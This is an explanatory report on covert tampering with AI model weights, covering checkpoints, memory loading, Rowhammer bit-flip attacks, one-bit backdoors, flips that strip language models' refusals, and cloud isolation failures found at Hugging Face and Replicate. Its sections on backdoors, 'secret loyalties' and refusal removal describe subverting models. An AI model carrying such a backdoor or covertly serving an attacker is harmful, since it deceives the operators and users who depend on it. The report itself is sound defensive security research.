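# Tampering with the weights of a running AI model: routes, evidence and defences

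## What it means to change a running model's weights

Weight modification is an unauthorised change to the learned numbers that determine how an AI model behaves. An attacker can make the change in a stored file before anyone runs the model, or in the memory of a machine that is already running it. Unlike weight theft, it doesn't require copying the numbers out of their owner's systems, only the ability to write to them. Quite a few people and organisations have that ability at some point between the end of a model's training and the moment a user reads its answer.

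A neural network passes data through layers of small processing units called neurons, and a weight is the strength of the connection between two neurons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that an algorithm adjusts these strengths during training when the model makes mistakes. The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a law on large AI developers, defines a weight in nearly the same way, as a number that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. Nobody writes these numbers by hand, so a reviewer has no readable original to check a weight against and can only compare it with an earlier copy that someone has reason to trust.

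### From checkpoint to memory

Developers store weights in a checkpoint, which is one or more files. In the safetensors format, a checkpoint is a short header followed by the raw numbers. As PyTorch, a machine-learning software project, points out, it contains nothing executable, so loading it cannot run hostile code. This protects the machine that loads the file, but it doesn't protect the weights from tampering, because an altered weight is still a valid number.

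Weight files are large. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a small model with 1.8 billion weights at two bytes each, or 3.6 gigabytes. Big models often exceed 100 gigabytes. All the weights have to reach the memory of a GPU, the type of chip that does most of the arithmetic, before the model can answer anything.

An inference engine, the software that runs a model for its users, loads the weights into GPU memory. *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) divides the start-up of two common engines, vLLM and SGLang, into three stages. The engine first starts its own processes. Next it reads the weights from disk into the server's main memory, one block of numbers at a time, and copies them into GPU memory. Finally it sets aside working space and compiles the routines for answering requests. For one model with 30 billion weights, these stages took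 vLLM 26, 58 and 23 seconds. When a model runs on several GPUs, the engine usually splits each block among them, so no single GPU holds the whole model.

The Safetensors documentation notes that the GPU always works from its own copy of the weights. The server's main memory may hold another copy. Kabakibo and colleagues timed loading with the checkpoint already cached there, so the engine never had to read the disk. Once loading ends, the engine answers every request from the GPU's copy, and the weights in the file and those in GPU memory can come to differ.

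Some of the differences are legitimate. Many operators quantise a model, storing its weights in fewer bits to save memory and cost, and an engine can do this during loading. According to vLLM's *Online Quantization*, the engine can load a 16-bit checkpoint and convert most of its weights to 8 bits as it does so. AMD's *Online quantization guide* describes the same process for another engine and adds that the checkpoint on disk stays unchanged. The bits in memory then match no file that the developer published, so a defender who compared the two directly would find differences almost everywhere, even without tampering.

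Other differences are faults. Cosmic radiation and electromagnetic interference occasionally flip a bit in memory, and *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers can cause such flips on purpose. The engine will use a changed weight exactly as it used the old one. *FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) showed that such corruption can persist across requests until someone reloads the model or resets the device, while the file on disk stays unchanged.

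### Who can write to the weights

Before a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, the people who can change them are mostly the ones who made them. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI systems, notes that junior researchers often have direct access to weights and that senior executives can often override security controls. It recommends that more than one person approve a model before it goes into production. An intruder who takes over an engineer's account gets the same access as that engineer.

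Other firms may handle the model before it reaches users. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) lists organisations that adapt it to a specialised field, services that compress it or tune it for particular hardware, and the operators who run it. The first two legitimately produce new checkpoints, each of which needs a new signature if anyone downstream is to verify it.

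The developer then uploads the checkpoint to a model hub, a site from which others download it. Hugging Face's *Advanced Access Control in Organizations with Resource Groups* describes how one hub divides permissions within an organisation. Members with the "read" role cannot alter files, "contributors" can alter the repositories they created, and members with the "write" or "admin" role can alter any repository in their group. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) assumes an attacker who might be a malicious maintainer, might have taken over a publishing account, or might intercept traffic between a mirror site and the user, which requires no role at the hub.

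A hosting company downloads the checkpoint and keeps it in its own storage, where its administrators and deployment software can replace it. Banerjee and Aarne are particularly worried about a "model swap", in which an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and substitutes it for the legitimate one. The server loads the weights from storage into memory, where the inference engine, the system software beneath it and anyone who administers the machine can write to them. An attacker without write permission may also be able to change them, for example through Rowhammer, a hardware fault in which repeated access to one row of memory flips bits in neighbouring rows.

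Some models end up on a phone, a car or a robot. The manufacturer can change the weights through software updates. The person holding the device may be the attacker, and they have physical access to it for as long as they like, which no outsider has to a server in a locked data centre.

Signatures can protect much of this route. Google (2025) proposes that users verify a model's signature when it is uploaded to a hub, when it is selected for an application, and when it is used to train another model. In the more detailed check described in *BadEngram* (2026), the producer signs a list of digests, short fingerprints computed from each file, and the operator recomputes them before loading. In a trial on a full production checkpoint, the check accepted the original, rejected an altered version, and identified the six blocks of weights that the attack had changed. But it works on files and does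 not detect changes made after verification. Spoczynski and Melara describe the same weakness as a gap between the time of check and the time of use.

### Theft, sabotage and subversion

Information security traditionally has three aims: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data stay free of unauthorised changes) and availability (a system works when people need it). Stealing a model's weights breaches confidentiality, while tampering with them breaches integrity. Tampering can also affect availability if the operator has to take a damaged model offline.

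An attacker can steal weights without altering them, or alter them without stealing them. Openly published weights have no confidentiality left to lose, but a hospital or bank that runs them still depends on having the right ones. Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity has received less attention than confidentiality or availability. Companies have a financial reason to prevent outages, and the research organisation RAND has published a framework for protecting weights from theft, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no equivalent for integrity. California's law does cover both theft and tampering, counting unauthorised access to, modification of, or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident if it results in death or bodily injury.

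Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity by their purpose. Sabotage makes a model work worse, for example by making it less intelligent, or slower and more expensive to run. Subversion makes it serve the attacker while it appears to work normally. Their examples of subversion include a steady political slant, which evaluators can find by asking enough political questions, and backdoors, which are harder to find because the hidden behaviour appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. They also include what they call secret loyalties, where a model would pursue the attacker's interests on its own initiative and without any trigger. They thought secret loyalties were beyond the models of the time, but possible in the near future.

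Banerjee and Aarne consider sabotage relatively easy to detect with benchmarks. Banerjee is more cautious in a separate essay, arguing that an attack could hurt a model's real work without lowering its benchmark scores, and that even a visible drop may be hard to trace to its cause. The essay's historical example is Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian centrifuges by altering how they ran while it reported normal readings to their operators.

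### Poisoned data and fine-tuned copies

An attacker can also corrupt a model without directly changing its weights, by planting material in its training data. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They rank this kind of attack, called data poisoning, well above direct changes to weights as a threat. Weight modification alters a good version that already exists. In poisoning, the developer's own training process produces the bad weights, and the developer saves, signs and ships them as the official version, so every later check against that version will pass.

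Comparing a model's weights with a trusted earlier copy is a practical way to tell modification from poisoning. The comparison can expose modification but not poisoning, because a poisoned model never had a clean copy. A model swap can involve both. The attacker may well use poisoned data to make the replacement, but replacing the victim's weights is modification, and comparing digests would reveal it.

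Whether a change to a model's weights counts as tampering also depends on whether the people who rely on the model, or the party responsible for it, agreed to the change. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data, changes weights by design. Someone who downloads an open model and fine-tunes a private copy has not tampered with anyone's system, even if the aim is to stop the model from refusing harmful requests. Horvath and colleagues concede this about open models, which anyone can run without safeguards on their own hardware. They conclude that tampering matters where the model is bound to a device, either because its weights never leave the device or because the model controls what the device does. However, it is tampering if the owner of a private copy slips it into a distribution path where other people expect the original, even though the copy's weights are the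 same as when it was private.

### Lasting and temporary changes

A change to a stored checkpoint persists across restarts and reaches every server that loads the file. A change in memory affects one running copy of the model, and reloading the weights from a clean file removes it.

How much this matters depends on how often an operator reloads the model. Yuan and colleagues name four usual occasions: a provider loads a rarely used model on request, adds copies during a burst of traffic, updates the weights or the configuration, or recovers from a crash. All four spread a change made in the file but, as a rule, not one made in a single server's memory. An attacker who alters memory therefore has a better target in a busy, stable service than in one that loads models on demand, where the altered copy might be gone within the hour. According to Yuan and colleagues, reloading takes about 50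 seconds for models under 10 billion weights, 160 seconds at around 70 billion and 300 seconds above 400 billion. This delay may matter more on a phone or a robot than in a data centre with spare machines, which can surely tolerate a five-minute reload now and then.

Restarting a model does not always restore clean weights. *Tangram* (2025), a research design for faster loading, keeps weights in GPU memory after a copy of the model shuts down, so that the next copy can start without fetching them again. Any change in those weights would presumably carry over. The cached files that Kabakibo and colleagues used raise a milder form of this problem, since a reload also brings back any corruption in the file it reads. *BitFlipScope* (2025) mentions devices outside the data centre, systems short of memory and models that their operators update in place, where the corrupted version may be the only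 one available. In such cases, a change in memory can last as long as a change on disk.

### What "covert" requires

A covert change has to last long enough to serve its purpose, go unnoticed in ordinary use and testing, and not reveal who made it. An attacker who wants one wrong decision at a known time may need the change to last only minutes, whereas one who wants a coding model to plant flaws in the software it writes could need it to last for months.

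Developers evaluate a model before they deploy it, so those tests miss any later change to the weights in memory. Banerjee and Aarne are nonetheless fairly confident that crude changes would be noticed. Weights set to zero are easy to spot, and random noise raises the model's error rate sharply above the figures that developers log for each checkpoint during training. That argument covers careless damage to a developer's own snapshots. It is weaker for a small, deliberate change to a copy on someone else's server, where there may be no such log. Banerjee also concedes in the essay that developers may have the information to detect an attack without looking for one, and fast-moving developers may well skip the check.

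Backdoors evade testing better. Banerjee notes, however, that one triggered by many ordinary inputs would probably be found before release, while one triggered by an obscure phrase could stay hidden but would affect only the few people whose inputs contain it. An attacker who changes the weights after testing can use a common trigger without those tests finding it, though users may still notice.

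A single flipped bit looks the same whether a cosmic ray or an attacker flipped it. The defence by Tahmasivand and colleagues doesn't distinguish the two, because either can do the same harm. An investigator has to distinguish them but may find little evidence, because the reload that repairs the model also erases the altered weights. Banerjee and Aarne count the fear of attribution among the main restraints on states, which suggests that states would accept some difficulty to use a route that leaves so few traces. An attacker who alters a checkpoint is more likely to be identified. The altered checkpoint stays on the disk, where anyone with the original can compare the two, and the hub or the host may have a record of the account that put it there.

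## What a few changed bits can do to a model

A language model with 8 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, contains 128 billion bits. An attacker who relies on a hardware fault such as Rowhammer can usually flip only a small number of them. Most flips would make no noticeable difference, but researchers have found single flips that make a model produce nonsense, and others that leave it working normally until the attacker supplies a trigger.

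### How one flip changes a number

Many language models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, a binary form of scientific notation. In the half-precision format, one bit holds the sign, five hold the exponent and ten hold the mantissa, or significant digits. Write s for the sign bit, and e and m for the exponent and mantissa fields read as whole numbers. An ordinary weight then has the value

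(−1)ˢ × 2ᵉ⁻¹⁵ × (1 + m/1024)

*PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a weight of −0.1094, which is −1.75 × 2⁻⁴. The exponent is stored with 15 added, so −4 is stored as 11, or 01011 in binary. Flipping one of the mantissa bits changes 1.75 to 1.875, which moves the weight only slightly, to about −0.117. Flipping the top exponent bit changes 01011 to 11011, or 27. The exponent is then 12, and the weight becomes −1.75 × 2¹² = −7168, about 65,000 times its original size. Flipping the sign bit would give +0.1094, which is the same size but pushes the neuron in the opposite direction.

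Another 16-bit format, bfloat16 or BF16, has eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits. It covers a far wider range of values, so the same flip of the top exponent bit would turn −0.1094 into roughly −3.7 × 10³⁷. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) describes 2,400 trials with BF16 numbers. These were the intermediate results that a language model keeps in memory while it writes an answer, rather than weights. In some trials the output collapsed into incoherent or repetitive text. The top exponent bit caused about 72% of these collapses, and the three exponent bits below it caused the rest. No collapse came from a mantissa bit or the sign bit.

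One wrong weight can do so much damage because each layer adds up the products of its weights and inputs. A product thousands of times too large dominates the sum, and every later layer uses the corrupted result.

Quantisation limits the error that a flipped bit can cause. An 8-bit model typically stores each weight as a whole number between −128 and 127 and multiplies it by a scale factor that many weights share. One flip can change a weight by at most 128 steps, roughly the size of the largest weight on that scale. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) compared 32-bit floating-point and 8-bit weights in ResNet-18, a small image classifier. The floating-point model broke down after a single flip in a top exponent bit of a random weight, while 100 random flips lowered the 8-bit model's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

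Random flips are mostly harmless in other models too. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) flipped random sign bits in 48 image classifiers and found that for many designs even 100,000 flips did not consistently reduce accuracy. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports a similar experiment on OPT-125M, a very small language model, in which about three in every 10,000 eligible bits were flipped at random. Only 26 of 500 trials ended in catastrophic failure, although some of those failures depended on a single bit. Because random flips rarely hit the bits that matter, attackers choose the bits in advance in nearly all the attacks below.

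### Collapse

Rakin and colleagues then showed that well-chosen flips could ruin the accuracy of the 8-bit model that had withstood 100 random ones. That model, ResNet-18, sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. Flipping 13 of its 93 million bits reduced its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the same as guessing. The attack took 11 flips on the larger ResNet-50 and 17 on the older AlexNet. The flips were simulated, and the attacker knew all the weights.

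Language models have many more weights, and researchers had some reason to think this redundancy would protect them. In an earlier experiment, 500 sign flips left a Qwen model with 1.8 billion weights 94% accurate at judging whether a passage was positive or negative. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) cite that result and report a single flip that took the same model to 0%. They also tested seven newer models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, where guessing among the four options would score 25%.

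| Model | BF16 weights: accuracy before and after one flip | 8-bit weights: accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53% → 0% | 48% → 0%, one flip |
| Qwen3-4B | 69% → 0% | 71% → 0%, one flip |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% → 0% | 63% → 0%, one flip |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 68% → 0% | 69% → 0%, one flip |
| Qwen3-8B | 70% → 0% | 67% → 5%, one flip |
| Gemma3-12B | 72% → 0% | 64% → 4%, five flips |
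| Qwen3-14B | 77% → 0% | 79% → 8%, one flip |

All of these flips were simulated, and the scores are the attacker's best result from three runs on 100 questions each, so they show how bad the worst flip can be rather than what a typical flip does. A score of zero is much worse than guessing, which suggests that the model has stopped giving usable answers. Guo and colleagues call the attack "sneaky" because the altered weight stays within the normal range for its layer. That would hide it from a scan for extreme values, but users would surely notice a model that gets everything wrong.

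Flips chosen for their effect on MMLU also lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's scores on other tests, from 23% to 0% on grade-school mathematics and from 79% to 32% on a set of easy science questions.

Galil and colleagues tested a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, which has about 30 billion weights. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that it sends each piece of text through only a few of its many sub-networks. Even so, two sign flips in different sub-networks reduced its accuracy from 78% to 0%.

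Some models are less fragile than this. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) used five existing methods to select bits expected to cause damage in three language models. Each method produced a list of 64 bits per model, and the researchers simulated the flips one at a time. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Before any flips, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both have a perplexity below 10. On the most damaging list for each model, 61 of the 64 flips raised Llama's perplexity above 1,000, and 48 of the 64 raised Mistral's above 1,000. The other four lists produced at most six such flips in either model. In Gemma-2-2B, only three flips across all five lists had this effect.

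These results are compatible with those of Guo and colleagues, who searched for the single worst bit in each model. Wang and colleagues show that changing a promising-looking bit can do little, and that the effect depends heavily on the model. They suspect that Gemma is sturdier partly because it produces fewer extreme intermediate values, but they have not tested this.

Some flips made a model give the same output to many different inputs, often a blank or a line break, which an operator could easily spot. An operator who checked only benchmark scores could miss the damage from others. At least 14 of the flips in Llama-2-7B made it give the same answer to more than half of the questions but reduced its accuracy by less than a tenth.

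### Backdoors

Installing a backdoor takes more precision than making a model collapse, because the model must still work when the trigger is absent. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) introduced OneFlip, an attack that installs a backdoor in an image classifier by flipping one bit to make a single weight larger. On ordinary images, the input to that weight is small, so the change hardly matters. The trigger is a faint pattern that makes the input large. In the paper's illustration, the weight goes from 0.75 to 1.5, and the trigger raises its input from 0.1 to 10. The product rises from 0.075 to 15, enough to decide the classification.

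Li and colleagues tested OneFlip on four collections of images, including traffic signs and ImageNet, using models with 32-bit weights. On average, the altered models put 99.6% of images with the trigger in the attacker's chosen category, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.06%. Without the flip, the trigger succeeded 14% of the time on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, and less than 1% of the time on ImageNet. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li, 2025) reports an average success rate of 98.9% for quantised image models, with no average loss of accuracy.

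In real memory, only some cells can flip, their positions differ from one module to the next, and hammering a row often flips other bits too. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retested OneFlip on three modules of DDR4, a common type of main memory in desktops and servers. On the module with the fewest weak cells, the attack worked well against ResNet-20, a small classifier that started with 90% accuracy. On the module with the most, the attack's success rate fell to 66.7% and the model's accuracy on ordinary images fell to 64.2%. A larger classifier, VGG-16, fell from 93% to 52.5% accuracy on one module. An operator would probably notice drops this large, so the attack would no longer be covert.

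Roy and colleagues' own attack, ROBBIN, accounts for all the flips that a particular module will produce, including the unwanted ones. It achieved close to 90% success on all three modules while keeping accuracy above 83%. But it used between 70 and 434 flips on the 8-bit models instead of one, and both classifiers lost several points of accuracy, far more than the 0.06% reported for OneFlip.

Much of the 90% success rate came from ROBBIN's trigger, a visible patch covering about a tenth of the image. The patch alone fools an unaltered ResNet-20 49% of the time with 32-bit weights and 62% with 8-bit weights. On one module, the flips raised these rates to 90% and 95%. Roy and colleagues obtained a similar result with a larger network on ImageNet, reaching 97.7% success and losing 3.9 points of accuracy. They did not test transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

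### Lost refusals and chosen answers

Attackers can target more than a language model's accuracy. Coalson and colleagues made five open language models comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse, with success rates of 69 to 91%. They used Rowhammer on a workstation graphics card with GDDR6 memory and error correction (ECC) turned off.

Removing refusals changes how a model responds to a whole class of requests. *TFL* (2026) describes an attack that makes a language model give a chosen false answer to particular prompts while largely preserving its other answers. The attacker must know the weights and typically needs fewer than 50 bit flips. The paper contrasts this with SilentStriker, an earlier attack that makes a model's answers wrong but fluent, without letting the attacker choose them. Fluent errors are harder to notice than gibberish. Regular benchmark tests could still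 detect a general decline, but they might never reveal a false answer to one prompt.

In *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a much bolder claim, reporting that single bit flips in quantised language models can cause factual errors, weaken reasoning or produce malicious replies. The claim about malicious replies deserves scepticism. A panel of AI agents judged the replies, and the flips reported to make models malicious also cut their average accuracy to about 5%, compared with 57% after random flips. These flips seem more likely to have broken the models, so that they sometimes gave alarming replies, than to have made them serve an attacker.

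### From simulation to real memory

In a simulated attack, researchers change a number in software and run the model again. This measures what a flip would do, but not whether an attacker could make it. Guo and colleagues and Wang and colleagues obtained their single-flip results this way, and Galil and colleagues assume that the attacker can already write to the weights. A simulated attack can flip any of a model's billions of bits, but a real one depends on the right bit being stored in a weak memory cell. In Roy and colleagues' three modules, the share of memory pages with at least one flippable cell ranged from 7% to 61%.

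There is less evidence from real memory, and it covers smaller models. Most of the evidence for backdoors comes from image classifiers. The evidence for language models includes Coalson and colleagues' work on a graphics card, which builds on GPUHammer, an attack that brought Rowhammer to GPU memory. Yan and colleagues also report a bit flip in real memory that cut a language model's accuracy from 73.5% to 0%.

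Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of whether bit flips in real memory can make a model's accuracy collapse, reported in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*. They attacked six image and audio networks and four language models with between 1.5 and 3.8 billion weights on a server with DDR4 memory. Median accuracy fell to within 2.2 percentage points of random guessing for all ten models. The language models fell to exactly 25% on MMLU.

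These attacks used multiple flips. In simulation, half of the successful attacks on each model needed no more than 24. On the real server, the setup behind the reported accuracies flipped about 125 to 130 relevant bits each time a language model loaded. The attacker had less control over where the flips landed and compensated by using more of them. Flips outside the model's weights crashed the program in fewer than 3% of cases. Such crashes matter little for sabotage, but they make the operator reload the model and may prompt an investigation.

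### Why most attackers in these studies know the weights

Most of this research assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the model's architecture and weights. The attacker can flip only a few bits, so they need to know beforehand which ones will matter, and that depends on the values of the weights. A backdoor requires even more information, because the attacker has to fit the trigger to the altered weight. Someone who can only send questions to a model normally can't work this out.

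The assumption is realistic for openly published models, which anyone can download and study. Coalson and colleagues defend it by arguing that many commercial services run such models. For a closed model, an outsider would first have to steal the weights, but an insider might already have them.

The OneFlip team has described the risk in different ways. SecurityWeek's *OneFlip* quotes the team's conclusion that "the practical risk remains low", since many companies keep their models confidential and the attacker's program has to run on the same physical machine as the target. But Qiang Zeng, who led the team, also told SecurityWeek that the risk is high for an attacker with moderate resources, because companies often release their weights and cloud customers often share hardware. Both statements can be true because the risk depends on the operator. A bank running a well-known open model on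 a shared machine may meet both conditions for the attack, while a laboratory running a secret model on its own machines meets neither.

An operator can also make an attacker's knowledge outdated by training the model a little further. Li and colleagues retrained their classifiers for five rounds, then attacked them using what they knew of the old weights. Average success across all combinations of weight and trigger dropped to about 13% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet, but the best combinations still worked about 99% of the time. Retraining therefore makes any one attempt unlikely to succeed, but it does not remove the weakness. Quantising a model as it loads also changes the bits and may hinder an attacker in a similar way.

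An attacker needs less exact knowledge of the weights to make a model collapse. Wang and colleagues chose bits by studying three language models, then flipped the bits in the same positions in vision-language models, which accept images as well as text and contain modified copies of those language models. Many flips still worked even though the weights had changed. With the most damaging list for Llama-2-7B, all 64 flips at least halved the accuracy of the three vision-language models built on it. A company's adapted version of an open model may therefore still be vulnerable even if the company keeps it private.

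In November 2026, Abumandour and colleagues went further, with an attack that they say needs no weight values at all. Quantised models keep a small share of their numbers at higher precision, because rounding these would make the calculations less accurate. Flipping bits in those numbers does far more damage than flipping bits elsewhere, and almost any flip there helps, so the attacker doesn't have to choose particular bits. In simulation, the attack reduced models to guessing in 81.5% to 100% of runs, while up to 64 random flips spread across a whole language model did so in at most 12.5%.

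Continuing to train the six image and audio networks during the attack gave only partial protection. Four still collapsed in every run. The other two recovered some accuracy between flips and collapsed in 92% and 44% of runs.

This weakens the white-box assumption for sabotage, though the attacker still has to know the model's architecture and run a program on the same machine. The attack does not install backdoors or choose the model's answers. In 2025, Zeng described installing a backdoor without knowing the weights as an open challenge, and Abumandour and colleagues do not address it. *Invisible Hands* (2025) had already claimed to steer language models without knowing their weights, gradients or data. Abumandour and colleagues include that attack in their comparison, but say that a different one was the only earlier attack on weights to need neither the full weights nor test data. The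 two papers evidently disagree about what *Invisible Hands* requires.

### Frontier-scale models

No one appears to have publicly demonstrated bit flips making a precise, lasting and hidden change in a model as large as those of the leading AI companies. Researchers have shown parts of such an attack in different systems. OneFlip is precise and hard to notice, but it targets image classifiers. *TFL* comes closest to a precise change in a language model. Coalson and colleagues studied language models with up to 70 billion weights and attacked five models in real memory. But their attack removes refusals, which affects a broad range of answers, and anyone who tests refusals can detect it.

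It is also unclear whether size would protect a larger model. Guo and colleagues counted the single bit flips that could each push a model's MMLU score below the level of random guessing. Among their top 100 candidates, they found 53 in Qwen3-1.7B, 15 in Qwen3-4B, 38 in Qwen3-8B and 40 in Qwen3-14B, with no steady trend by size. Yan and colleagues, however, report that smaller models are more vulnerable. Both papers studied models far below frontier scale, and academic researchers rarely have access to the weights of the largest closed models. The lack of a demonstration at that scale is therefore weak evidence of what a state with stolen weights could do.

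Changes made only in memory, including ROBBIN's backdoor, disappear when the model is next reloaded from a clean file. Roy and colleagues have not tested whether live monitoring would expose ROBBIN before then. Regular checks of the weights in memory could catch a flip that goes unnoticed in ordinary use.

The limit of a few bits applies mainly to attackers who depend on hardware faults. Someone with permission to write to the weights can change as many bits as they like, or replace the whole model. Write access is probably the easier route to a precise and lasting change in a very large model.

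## Shared cloud machines and failures of isolation

Cloud companies rent the same hardware to many customers, who may have no reason to trust each other. Under this arrangement, called co-tenancy, an attacker may be able to run code on the hardware that holds someone else's weights just by renting computing time. Whether the attacker can reach the weights themselves depends on how the provider divides its machines and whether the software that divides them has flaws.

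### Whole machines, virtual machines and containers

The simplest arrangement is to rent a whole machine to one customer at a time. No other customer's weights are in memory during the rental, so the main risk is what one customer leaves behind for the next. The provider therefore has to clear the memory and disks between rentals. This arrangement suits very large models, which fill several GPUs and leave little capacity to share.

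A provider can also divide a server into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. A program called a hypervisor keeps their memory separate. With "passthrough", the hypervisor assigns a whole GPU to one virtual machine. Platform9's *GPU Partitioning Strategies*, a guide from a cloud software company, recommends this for large training jobs because it gives one workload exclusive use of the card's processors and memory.

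Containers are a lighter alternative. A container packages a program with the files it needs. All the containers on a server share the host's operating system, which limits what each of them can see. Kubernetes is widely used software for managing containers across many servers. According to Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE*, Kubernetes gives a container an entire GPU by default, even if the container needs only a fraction of it. Two customers' weights will therefore often be on different cards. But the customers still share the host's operating system and its GPU driver, the software that controls the cards, and a flaw in either could expose one customer to the other.

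### Sharing one GPU

A small model may leave most of a GPU idle, so providers have several ways to run more than one program on a card. In all of them, programs find their data through page tables, which map the addresses a program uses to physical memory. The driver gives each program its own tables, and a program cannot reach memory that its tables leave out. The tables are stored in GPU memory, and *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used Rowhammer to corrupt them and reach other programs' data.

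In time-slicing, programs take turns on the whole GPU. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* warns that it provides no memory isolation, while Google Cloud says that it isolates each program's address space in software. The two statements are probably about different kinds of isolation. Page tables stop one program from reading another's data, but nothing reserves a share of the memory for each program. The Kubernetes documentation gives the example of a container that disrupts the others on the card by taking more memory than expected. Google Cloud recommends time-slicing for work that comes in bursts, such as several people testing prototypes, where full isolation may be unnecessary.

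NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs run on a GPU at once. NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* says that each program has a fully isolated address space, but that a fatal error in one forces every other program on that GPU to exit. MPS normally serves only one user account at a time. Administrators can turn on a multi-user mode, but this removes the isolation between users, and NVIDIA tells them to make sure first that they can safely do without it. Google Cloud considers MPS best for cooperating processes in a single application. It looks like a poor choice for unrelated users, although Lin and colleagues say that containers belonging to different users do share GPUs this way.

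Multi-Instance GPU, or MIG, divides the card in hardware into up to seven partitions, each with its own processors, memory and path to that memory, including cache banks and memory controllers. NVIDIA offers it on data-centre cards from its Ampere generation onwards and markets it to cloud companies with many customers. A provider can also time-slice a partition, and Google Cloud recommends doing so to get more use out of the card. Programs sharing that partition then have no hardware barrier between them, so a customer of a service that uses MIG still needs to ask who else is in the same partition.

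A virtual GPU gives a virtual machine what looks like its own graphics card, with a fixed amount of memory that, according to NVIDIA, stays reserved until the administrator removes the virtual GPU. The virtual machines can either take turns on the GPU's processors or each have a MIG partition. NVIDIA describes turn-taking as a low-cost, general-purpose option and recommends partitions where several customers share a card. In both cases an attacker has to get past the hypervisor as well as the GPU's own protections, which is a higher barrier than a container.

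### Sharing a hosted model

Far more people share AI hardware without renting it, by sending prompts to a model run by an inference provider. The provider uses the same copy of the weights to answer all of them. Users can influence what the model writes, but they can't choose which programs run on the GPU. Most of the bit-flip attacks described earlier require the attacker to run a program on the same machine as the model, so sending prompts isn't enough to carry them out.

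However, sharing a copy of the weights increases the effect of a successful attack. An attacker who alters a popular hosted model can affect every user whose requests go to that copy, whereas altering one renter's private copy harms that renter and the people who use their service.

On platforms that accept customers' own models, a customer may be able to run code as well as prompt a model. Some model formats can contain code as well as numbers, and the platform may run that code when it loads the file. Flaws in the software that receives requests can also give an attacker control of a server. Researchers have found both problems in widely used products.

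### Uploaded models that ran code

In 2024, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, tested what an uploaded model could do at Hugging Face. They took GPT-2, a small, old language model, and added code to it using pickle, a Python file format that can run code when a program loads it. Hugging Face scanned such files and flagged dangerous ones, but still ran them because many users depended on the format. The altered model answered ordinary questions normally, but carried out the researchers' commands when a prompt contained a chosen keyword. This backdoor was in the software around the model rather than in its weights.

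From inside the service, the researchers obtained secrets belonging to the cluster, the group of servers that Kubernetes was managing. Wiz concluded that an attacker could have used this access to reach other customers' private models, but it did not report opening or changing any.

Wiz found another flaw in Spaces, the part of Hugging Face that hosts customers' applications. Spaces stored many customers' packaged applications in one internal registry, and code that ran during the build of one customer's application could overwrite other customers' packages. If a package included a model's weights, an attacker could presumably have replaced those too. Wiz advised Hugging Face to require authentication for the registry and to block containers from obtaining their server's credentials. The two companies worked together on the repairs.

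Wiz found a related problem at Replicate, another company that hosts customers' models, and reported it in January 2024. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how its researchers uploaded their own container and from there reached a queue that held several customers' requests and answers. They planned to use another of their own accounts as the target. They diverted a request and showed that they could change the model's answer before it was returned. Replicate fixed the problem promptly, and Wiz says that it exposed no customer data.

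The Replicate test is the clearest demonstration of tampering at a hosting company, although the researchers did not change the weights. To a customer, an altered answer looks the same whether the attacker changed the model or intercepted its output. If the attacker only intercepted the output, an operator who compared the weights with a clean copy would find nothing wrong.

### Escapes from containers

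The NVIDIA Container Toolkit connects containers to GPUs, and many cloud services depend on it. Part of it runs on the host with high privileges, outside the containers it sets up, so a flaw there can let a program escape its container. NVIDIA has fixed at least three serious flaws of this kind since 2024.

Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025), in *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, a conference talk by two Wiz researchers, described the earliest of these flaws. The flaw let anyone who controlled a container's contents read the host's files, and the researchers tested it on two commercial services. At Replicate, they found a password that again gave them access to the queue of prompts and answers. At DigitalOcean's Paperspace service, they found powerful credentials for a cluster of more than 700 servers, which gave access to customers' models, source code and secrets. They listed interference with answers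 at Replicate as a possible consequence and reported no altered models at either company. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.16.2 of the toolkit, and Wiz worked with both hosting companies to repair their systems.

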